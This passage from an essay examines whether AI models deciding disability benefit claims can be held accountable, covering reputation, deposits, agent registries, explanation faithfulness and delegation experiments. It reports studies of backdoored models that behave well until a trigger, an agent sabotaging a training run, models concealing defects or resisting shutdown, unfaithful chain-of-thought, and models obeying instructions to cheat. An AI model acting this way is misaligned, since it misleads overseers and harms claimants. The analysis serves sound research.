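The calculation assumes that the reviewers can recognise a mistake, which is hard when a claim includes two conflicting medical reports. It also assumes that future claims resemble the 300 and that the system stays the same. If the developer releases a new version, the record describes the old one. Hu and colleagues propose binding an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation and triggers a new evaluation.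 An agency could get much of the benefit by repeating its tests after every change.

They go further and argue that a model's score is systematically misleading, since a model may behave better under evaluation than in use. They cite experiments in which models behaved well until a particular trigger appeared, even after safety training. Researchers had deliberately built in that behaviour, so the experiments show that tests can miss such a fault but not how common it is. Checking a random sample of real decisions would reduce the risk, because a model would have fewer clues about which cases were being checked.

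However good such a record is, it does not supply the deterrent half of reputation.

### Whether a model needs deterring

A defender of delegation can reply that deterrence is a remedy for human weaknesses that a model may not have. Unlike the officer, the model saves no time or trouble by skimming the reports. In terms of the care condition, checking takes the model almost no effort, so it may not matter that the expected penalty is zero. The model also has no career to protect, so it has no personal motive to make defensive choices, such as refusing doubtful claims because refusals never get anyone into trouble.

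This reply seems largely right about routine care. But some temptation to save effort remains, because the agency pays for the computing and can buy a cheaper model or have the model read only summaries. Training can also introduce habits that resemble defensive choices, for example if the model was trained on the agency's past decisions and many of them were defensive.

DeBardeleben agrees that better training improves behaviour and expects many AI systems to outperform many people. He worries about cases where a rule competes with the immediate task, such as when an agent must get a simulation to finish but must not hide a fault. A model's learned goals can differ from those its developers intended. In simulations by Anthropic that he cites, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. The cases were artificial, so they don't show how often a model deciding benefit claims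 would do something similar.

Deterrence covers situations nobody foresaw, which training may not do. An officer who fears the tribunal has a reason to look again at anything odd in the file, including problems no manual mentions. A well-trained model might do the same, but only if its training carries over to unfamiliar problems. Only evidence can settle whether it does, and that evidence is hardest to gather for the rare cases where it matters most.

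### The developer's reputation

The developer has a reputation to lose, and Klein and Leffler's reasoning about firms applies to it. Hu and colleagues accept something like this for companies in general. They argue that reputation depends on having a body that persists and can suffer, but that a company can have a reputation because its shareholders can lose money and its executives can face prosecution. This seems to imply that a model can borrow a reputation from the people behind it.

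How well the threat of losing customers works on a developer depends on the kind of error. As an invented example, suppose an agency uses one model to decide 50,000 claims a year, and a fault in how the model weighs conflicting reports leads to wrong refusals in 1% of them. That makes 500 errors with a single cause. If a fifth of them come to light, the agency has 100 similar cases, which are much easier to trace to their source than one officer's slip. The agency can then switch to a competitor. Because models are easy to replace, punishing the model is pointless, but the threat to its developer is more credible.

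The developer has less at stake in an isolated mistake. The warehouse worker's claim is a tiny part of its business, and it can point out that the agency wrote the prompt and chose the documents. DeBardeleben accepts that the firm should answer for what its model does, and says his argument depends on this, but he is concerned with what happens before the decision. The firm's liability determines who pays afterwards, but it protects the claimant in advance only if it leads someone to build in a check, such as requiring approval from someone other than the proposer.

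Hu and colleagues think holding the operator accountable works for today's services, where someone identifiable runs the agent. They expect it to work less well as agents pass tasks to other agents, and to fail for agents that have no owner. The benefits agency is an example of the first case, which is the easiest of the three.

### Models that care what happens to them

DeBardeleben accepts that future models could in principle have lasting preferences about their own continued use, and that the threat of withdrawal could then influence them much as the threat of dismissal influences the officer. Most current systems have no such preferences, and whatever continuity they have usually lies in the software around them.

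He doubts that anyone should create such preferences. A model with a strong interest in keeping its position might resist being shut down or conceal its defects. At the agency, such a model would have a reason to word its refusals so that reviewers missed the weak ones. Deterrence would work only if the agency could impose sanctions reliably without giving the model new reasons to escape its control.

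Officers hide mistakes for the same reason, and agencies employ them anyway. But an officer who covers up an error affects only the claims he handles, and his colleagues may notice. A model that settles every claim would write the reasons for all of them. Hu and colleagues add that learning continuously from experience might make models somewhat sensitive to sanctions, but would also keep changing their behaviour. Their past records would then be less useful for predicting what they will do.

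### Cheap names

If nobody can make a model care about sanctions, an alternative is to attach something valuable to it that would be lost if it misbehaved. Developers of online markets for AI agents are trying this with public ratings and money deposits. In these markets, an agent can hire another that it has never dealt with and whose owner may be anonymous.

The main obstacle, which predates language models, is that a trader with a bad rating can drop it and come back as a newcomer if new names are free. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in a 2001 study of online pseudonyms, which Hu and colleagues rely on heavily. Other traders can protect themselves by treating every newcomer badly until it has earned a record, which makes starting again unattractive. Friedman and Resnick showed that, when anyone can enter freely, no equilibrium does better than imposing these "dues" on newcomers,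 so honest newcomers are treated badly because dishonest ones exist.

Free names also allow Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities to praise one agent or disparage another. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation score that treats all participants alike can be immune to such attacks. A market can therefore give some reviewers more weight than others, or make identities harder to obtain.

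Both remedies are ordinary for a public agency, which hires officers under their legal names and buys software from registered companies. The problem arises when the party behind the agent is unknown or can disappear.

### How a deposit changes the calculation

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when reputation is enough to keep such an agent honest. In their model, a better reputation attracts more business. In each period the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or it can take a large share of the money it handles and start again with a poor reputation. A market can also require a deposit proportional to the agent's business, which the agent loses if it cheats.

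Let $v$ be the amount of business that the agent's reputation brings in. Cheating captures a share $\theta$ of it, the deposit is a share $\kappa$, and starting again costs a fixed amount $R$. Honest work earns a fee $f$ per unit of business, but costs $c_o(\kappa v)$ because the deposit can't earn money elsewhere, and $c(q)$ to provide service of quality $q$. With $\delta$ as the discount factor, cheating pays if

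$$(\theta-\kappa)\,v - R + \delta V_{\text{new}} \;>\; f v - c_o(\kappa v) + \max_q\left[-c(q) + \delta V(q)\right]$$

$V_{\text{new}}$ is the value of continuing from the poor reputation, and $V(q)$ is the value of the reputation that honest work of quality $q$ would produce. The left side is the one-time gain, minus the forfeited deposit and the cost of the reset, plus what the agent can still earn afterwards.

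A better reputation gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. These two effects are easiest to compare when reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. Honest work then earns $f v$ in every period, which is worth $f v/(1-\delta)$ in total. Without a deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if $\theta$ exceeds $f/(1-\delta)$, that is, if the agent can steal more than all its future fees are worth.

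In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set the maximum business at 1. They assume that a cheat can take 70% of the business, that the fee is 6%, and that a reset costs 0.05 and leaves the agent with business of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, future fees are worth 60% of the business, which is less than a cheat can take, so the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. Without a deposit, cheating is profitable once the agent has more than about 45% of the maximum business. The last row below adds a 10% deposit and assumes that locked-up money could have earned 3% per period.

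| Business | Deposit | Value of cheating | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0.165 | 0.180 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.655 | 0.600 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.555 | 0.570 |

The agent with the modest reputation stays honest, while the one with the excellent reputation cheats. A 10% deposit is enough to prevent cheating at every level of business.

The deposit also costs honest agents money. In this example they lose earnings equal to 0.3% of their business, or 5% of their fee income. A deposit of 30% would cost them 15% of their fee income. Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger deposit never raises the quality of service that always-honest agents choose, and may lower it, because each customer is worth less to them and they have less reason to invest in winning more. The researchers recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents fraud.

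The model assumes that misconduct always brings the penalty. If only one wrong decision in five came to light, a 10% deposit would put just 2% of the business at risk on average, but honest agents would still have to lock up the full 10%. Stolen money is also easier to notice than a careless reading of a medical file, so a deposit would do less for the warehouse worker than for a customer whose payment was stolen.

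A deposit must also belong to somebody. The agent in the equation wants money and plans ahead to get it, which describes a firm or an anonymous owner better than a language model. If the benefits agency required its supplier to post a deposit, the supplier would have a reason to test the model more thoroughly, but the model would read the file as before until somebody changed the model.

### Ratings in an open registry

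ERC-8004, a standard for agents on public blockchains, includes a reputation system but leaves others to solve the problem of names that are easy to create. It went live in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

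| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

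Most of the roughly 173,000 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a link to a file describing them. Some may be names that people reserved for later use, but agents that didn't become active within about a day of registration rarely did afterwards.

The ratings were no more reliable. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The registry also lets reviewers enter almost any number, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack, but the typical agent would still need only one extra rating of 100 to raise its average to 90.

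Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer and flagging groups that shared a source. A shared source does not prove coordination, because unrelated people might receive their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

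The designers of ERC-8004 had warned that fake identities could distort unfiltered averages, and they expected other services to filter and weigh the ratings, but no adequate services had yet emerged. The results therefore describe an unfinished system in its first months. Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring proof of a real transaction, replacing the average with a more robust measure such as the median, and making more influential ratings more expensive to submit. These changes would make the ratings more informative, but they would deter misconduct only if the agent's owner had something to lose from a bad score.

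### Earning authority step by step

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, gives reputation a larger role. It treats reputation as a public record that helps predict how reliable an agent will be, and trust as the standard each delegator sets for a particular task. Agents with little trust would face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while agents with good records would work with less supervision. The system would automatically withdraw permissions from an agent whose score dropped suddenly.

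They also want each agent to stake money before it starts a task. The delegator then has a fixed period to challenge the result by staking a matching amount. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. Errors found later would still lower the agent's reputation.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to have a strong incentive to be reliable, because a damaged reputation would limit their future earnings. Hu and colleagues would deny that an agent itself can have such an incentive. This disagreement matters less in practice, because automatic limits on an agent's permissions work whether or not it cares about them. An agency could start by letting a model settle only claims in which all the medical evidence agrees, then extend its authority if its record stayed good and reduce it if errors appeared.

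Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. At the agency, this could happen without any intent to deceive. Thousands of correct decisions on claims with consistent evidence would be a poor guide to how the model handles claims where two doctors disagree, so the agency would need a record specific to those claims. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a portfolio of separate credentials for different skills, which would help.

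Their dispute procedure fits the disability claim less well. It protects the delegator, here the agency, which may be content with a wrong refusal that saves it money. The claimant is not a party to the contract between the agency and its supplier. Even if the rules let her challenge the decision, she could hardly afford a matching deposit without an income.

### Arresting the software

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests making AI agents themselves targets for legal action when they have no identifiable owner. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as needed. A court could then sanction an AI agent even if nobody had decided whether it was conscious or given it the vote.

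Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their precedent. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship. If nobody comes forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgement. Leibo and colleagues imagine a similar procedure for an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The system would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identifier, so that a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

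Arresting a ship works largely because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it. Seizing software would achieve less if another copy were already running elsewhere. Seizing the agent's money seems more promising, because the money could compensate the person the agent had harmed, whether or not the threat of losing it changed the agent's behavior. But the benefits agency already has a legal address and a budget, so giving its model this kind of personhood would add little to what the claimant can already demand from the agency.

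## Whether a model's explanation counts as an account of its decision

A language model can seem very much answerable for its decisions. If it refuses a disability claim, the claimant can ask why and get an answer. She can also ask follow-up questions, which the model will probably handle faster and more patiently than a benefits officer would.

A fluent answer can still fail as an account of the decision. The stated reasons may not have caused the refusal. They may change when someone asks again or asks about a similar claim. Or perhaps no one is committed to them afterwards, so they don't limit the next decision.

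### Whether the stated reasons caused the output

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what led to the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that part of the model did something like looking up the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

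Most recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This should be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, since the answer can depend on it. To test whether it does, Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter when it was wrong and wrote detailed reasoning to support it. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

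In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the idea with models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence of candour.

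Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Answers are shorter, which may explain some of the gap, but the claimant would receive only the answer. All these rates are rough, since Young had earlier scored one set of cases in three ways and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

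Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests confuse leaving something out with getting it wrong. Any readable explanation of a huge computation must omit most of it. They had small models explain the same answers many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata. They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But the claimant gets only one letter, and if it omits the real reason, it does little for her that another draft might have included it.

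### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Sometimes a model has already settled on an answer, and the reasoning it goes on to write has little bearing on the decision. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start, well before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from the internal activity and from the text at closer to the same time, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step of reasoning. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% and hardly affected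 performance.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes detect whether a model would use a tool before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's internal activity to push it toward the opposite choice, its choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

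Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. With a small Google model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the easy problems, the model mostly got the right answer even when its written reasoning contained an error.

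In these experiments, a hard question is one that the model often gets wrong. A disability claim has no answer key, so we can't tell whether it is hard in this sense, and the fact that two medical reports conflict doesn't show that the model's reasoning matters to its decision. The model might find the claim easy, siding with the agency's doctor at once and then writing two pages about it.

Reading a model's reasoning closely may not show which steps affected its decision. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because both raised the possibility of a mistake. One left the chance unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to judge the steps from their text were poor at telling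 such steps apart. The study used small models solving mathematics problems, and a human auditor might do better than the model judges, but would have the same text to work from.

Training can reduce the problem of models writing reasoning after they have settled on an answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) cut this reasoning by 11% to 100% without making the models less accurate.

### Testing one refusal

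Suppose a model refuses a disability claim and writes in its letter that the claimant can do desk work, because she sat through a 40-minute examination by the agency's doctor. This is a sensible reason, and it contradicts her own doctor's statement that she can't sit for more than half an hour. The clerk who took her first call also wrote "probably exaggerating" in the file, but the letter doesn't mention this note.

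The agency can change one thing in the file at a time and run the case again. Because outputs vary, it needs many runs of each version. These results are invented:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| A few sentences reworded with the same meaning | 91 |
| She had to stand up after ten minutes | 90 |
| Clerk's note removed | 31 |
| Clerk's note removed, and she had to stand up after ten minutes | 30 |

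*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets the standard that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if it influenced the decision. The letter fails this standard because it cites the examination, which made no difference, and omits the note, which had a large effect. If refusals had dropped to 10 when she had to stand up, the stated reason would have met the standard.

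The reworded version is included because trivial edits can change a model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can do this, and that asking for an explanation can affect the decision itself, so the agency has to ask for reasons in every run or in none. The last row is included because the note alone might be enough for a refusal. Changing the examination could then seem to make no difference, even though the model had relied on both.

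The claimant could also ask what would have changed the result. If the answer is that a specialist's report would have been enough, the agency can add one to the file and check whether the model now grants the claim. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this check, counting an explanation as faithful only if the proposed change flips the model's decision.

These tests show what the model tends to do with a file, but not what happened in the one run that produced her letter. They also cover only the factors that somebody thinks to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest possible factors, then tested them on seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. When they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4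 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The effect was small, and the added sentence did not change the decision for most applicants.

An agency might reply that a refusal letter only has to justify the refusal, so if 40 minutes of sitting does show that the claimant can do desk work, the refusal is correct whatever caused it. This is a good reply when the rules dictate the result, but a much weaker one when they leave room for judgement, because a respectable reason may then be available for either outcome. Arcuschin and colleagues tested a pair of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and either explanation would look fine on its own. The stated reason for the rejection was the applicant's debts relative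 to income, and the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts.

### Whether the reasons survive questioning

A tribunal that doubts an officer's reason for a decision will usually test it against a different case. If he says he preferred the agency's doctor because her examination was more recent, the tribunal can ask what he does when the more recent report favours the claimant.

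*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, help predict those models' decisions. Other models saw a decision by one of the 18, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted what that model would decide in a slightly different case. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they also saw its explanation. A model's own explanation helped a little more than one written by a different model that had reached the same answer, so models seem to have some information about how they decide.

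This is the best evidence that the explanations are worth having, but between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. For larger models, about 7% of explanations misled every predictor. If that rate carried over to benefit decisions, an agency deciding 50,000 claims a year would send about 3,500 letters that misled people about how it would treat a similar claim.

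The reasons a model gives also depend on who configured it. Nguyen and colleagues presented a small Llama model with invented dilemmas and sorted the reasons it gave. Originally, 40% appealed to rules or professional boundaries and 40% to moral principles such as fairness. After fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on examples of norm-breaking, 85% appealed to self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. When a system prompt then called for honesty and fairness, all of the fine-tuned model's reasons appealed to moral principles. When a prompt with the opposite message was given to the original model, 85% of its reasons appealed to self-interest. Each percentage is based on only about 20 responses, and a Qwen model's reasons were harder to change.

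Nguyen and colleagues argue that auditors should treat these reasons as testimony, even if the model produces them after deciding, because a forum judges the account it receives. That makes sense for an auditor looking for a change across thousands of letters. It helps the claimant less, because the reasons in her letter may depend as much on the system prompt as on her file. The norm-breaking models also produced the most explicit and consistent reasons, which Nguyen and colleagues expect to make bad decisions harder to contest.

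### People also make up reasons

The officer may not know why he refused the claim either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

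In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) described an effect known as choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had turned down. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they gave reasons for choosing the face in front of them, sometimes citing details that only that face had.

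Barez and colleagues accept that people rationalise but think it fair to hold models to a higher standard. They say that in critical fields, others can check a person's reasons against documents, whereas people often rely on a model's reasoning without any such check. Training can also make a model's written reasoning differ from what drives its decisions, and researchers are allowed to examine a model's internals in ways that would not be allowed with a person's mind.

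The point about documents describes a habit, which an agency could change by checking a model's letter against the same file. The causes of the model's decision are easier to investigate than the causes of the officer's. A tester can have the model decide the same claim 500 times, with small changes and no memory of previous attempts, which nobody can do with the officer. If answerability only meant finding out what produced a decision, a well-tested model might be more answerable than the officer.

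A tribunal can learn a lot from the officer even if he has little insight into his own mind. It can compare what he says now with the note he made in March, and confront him with another claim in which he did the opposite. If his story changes, he has to explain why. His answer also binds him. Once he has told a tribunal that one 40-minute examination outweighs a letter from the claimant's own doctor, her advisers can quote this back at him when the next examination favours their client. Even a made-up reason can have lasting effects. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014) found that people who had been given the photograph they did not choose became more likely to choose that face later.

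A model used at the appeal has no memory of the decision made in March. It reads the file and the original letter and writes a new explanation, much as any other reader would. It may concede the claimant's point, but the concession isn't retained after the session ends. The agency can commit to the reason instead, by having an officer adopt it as his own or by publishing it as policy, so that the claimant has someone to hold to it. But she still gets a new justification from a person who did not weigh the evidence, and whether the law entitles her to more is a separate question.

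### What records can replace

An agency that can't offer a witness can still keep records.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt | Whether her doctor's letter reached the model | How much the letter counted |
| System prompt and settings | What the agency told the model to do, and who last edited the instructions | Which instruction affected her claim |
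| Model version | Which system to run again | What a withdrawn version would have done |
| Output and visible reasoning | What the model wrote | Whether the reasoning led to the decision |
| Approvals | Who signed, and when | Whether that person thought about the claim |

Some of this is better evidence than anything the officer could offer. If software cut off the file before her doctor's letter, the record proves it, whereas an officer who skipped the letter might not admit it or even remember.

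Companies seem keen to have records of an agent's reasoning. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) surveyed 370 executives who deal with AI governance, and 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. In ten interviews, practitioners valued records of the agent's reasoning and tool use above plain logs of inputs and outputs, because they wanted to see how it had reached a decision. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Records of tool use are solid evidence of what an agent did, but its stated reasoning deserves less confidence because models often leave out what influenced them.

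A record also has no effect until someone reads it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call explainability without accountability "description without judgement". In two experiments reported in Hüholt's *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), people saw a decision by an AI system and could choose whether to read an explanation. Interest was high on average but lower among people who wanted to protect their existing views, especially when the decision went against their own judgement. An officer who disagrees with the model may therefore be less inclined to read its reasons, although he is the person most likely to spot their flaws.

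The rerun tests work only while the same model is available, so keeping a file of old outputs is not enough. An appeal may come months after the refusal, when the developer has already replaced that version. The agency would have to secure access to it until the appeal period ends, or run the tests before it sends the letter.

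## How delegating changes conduct and blame

The care condition did not include the benefits officer's conscience. Experiments suggest that delegation also weakens conscience, and that the effect depends heavily on how people instruct the machine. If delegation left conscience unchanged, an agency could lose some of the deterrent effect of reputation and still get careful decisions from decent staff.

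### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a common test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls, reported the number after each one and received that many US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest participants earned 35 cents and those who always reported a six earned 60.

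The first study had 597 participants in the United States. Some reported their own die rolls, while the rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program. One group told the program exactly what to report for each number. Another chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. A third group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 participants, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so with each method.

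| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing examples | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal | About 15% |

The two studies gave almost the same results. Delegation was compulsory in the first, so the drop can't simply reflect dishonest people choosing to delegate.

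Köbis and colleagues think people resist cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, or have others see them that way. Someone who turns a dial towards profit states only a preference and leaves the program to work out the lie, while someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell the lie out. But even writing explicit rules made people less honest, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps people feel relieved just to have something else file the report.

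The figure for the dial probably overstates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so moving it a single notch counted as partial cheating. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. Participants could also gain no more than 25 cents by lying, and many people who would misreport a die roll for that amount would never wrongly refuse someone a pension. Still, earlier research has linked behaviour in this task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

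At the benefits agency, a manager under pressure to save money is unlikely to write a rule that says "refuse claimants whose doctors disagree", because it would look terrible to a tribunal and he might be uncomfortable with it himself. He would find it much easier to ask a model to keep spending under control, and the model might then refuse more valid claims without his having asked it to.

### How agents respond to a dishonest request

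People usually instruct a language model in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague. In the third study, 390 participants wrote one set of instructions for a person and another for a chatbot. Based on what participants later said they had wanted, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40% did. The study found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

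Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to follow written instructions for reporting die rolls and paid them extra for matching what the writer wanted. They gave the same task to GPT-4 and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When told to report honestly, people and models nearly always complied. When told to report a six every time, Llama complied in 79% of cases and the other three models in 98%, while many of the people reported the true rolls and gave up their bonus. People still often refused when the instructions had been written for a machine, so the wording does not explain the difference.

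A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount, and participants kept everything else. On average, they asked a machine agent to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, so this time they did request slightly more cheating from the machine. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

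Delegating to a model could produce more misconduct even if nobody's intentions got worse. An officer whose manager tells him to refuse valid claims may object, stall or call a journalist, whereas a compliant model would follow the instruction. On the other hand, an instruction typed into a system prompt leaves a record, unlike a private conversation, and Köbis and colleagues accept that delegating to machines may leave more evidence.

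The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating. They added a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting, and placed it either in the system prompt or after the user's request. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating, except when the ban came right after the request. This remedy is hard to rely on because someone has to foresee the exact misconduct, and a manager who wants the misconduct is unlikely to add the ban.

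All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the much stronger models in use at the end of 2026. The problem may remain, though, because the newer models in the experiment were harder to restrain than the oldest one. An agency could easily check its own model by sending it a few dozen improper instructions before deploying it.

In a supplementary study, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A model's track record therefore protects claimants only if the agency uses it to find an accurate model. An agency that wants to save money could use the same record to find the model that refuses claims most often.

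### Handing over a hard choice

The officer is more likely to be tempted by relief from an unpleasant decision than by money, since he doesn't keep the money when he refuses a claim. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of relief, with 5,639 participants.

Each participant faced a choice between two donations. If they did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation and pay for a mosquito net for one child. They could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. Neither choice affected their own pay. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten. Before choosing, everyone could hand the decision over and never learn the outcome. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI system they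 knew nothing about.

In the first experiment, with 800 mostly student participants, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. This is surprising because people generally say in surveys they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people's views change when the decision is theirs to make.

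People delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but they delegated to another person less often (15.9%, compared with 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the drop in delegation to humans. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another person, whereas an AI can seem like a different kind of procedure.

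People who delegated felt less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by a further 0.24 points if they delegated to an AI. These participants had chosen to delegate, so delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

The evidence on beliefs is firmer, because the researchers assigned people to the different versions at random. Participants rated how well AI could make decisions of this kind, again out of five. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average was 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people convince themselves that the AI is better when they need an excuse to use it. The shift is small, and the average stayed below the midpoint of the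 scale. Participants had been told almost nothing about the AI, which makes it less likely that they rated it higher simply because a real choice made them think harder about it.

The reasons participants gave in the first experiment also look like excuses. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Only about 27 participants delegated to a person, and 4% of them gave the first reason and 44% the second. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so those who expected it to decide better than they could were getting an imitation of other participants' decisions.

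People who found the choice hard delegated most often. In the second experiment, 41.0% of those who called the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy. If officers behave the same way, they will be most likely to delegate close claims like the warehouse worker's.

### What people already did with human delegates

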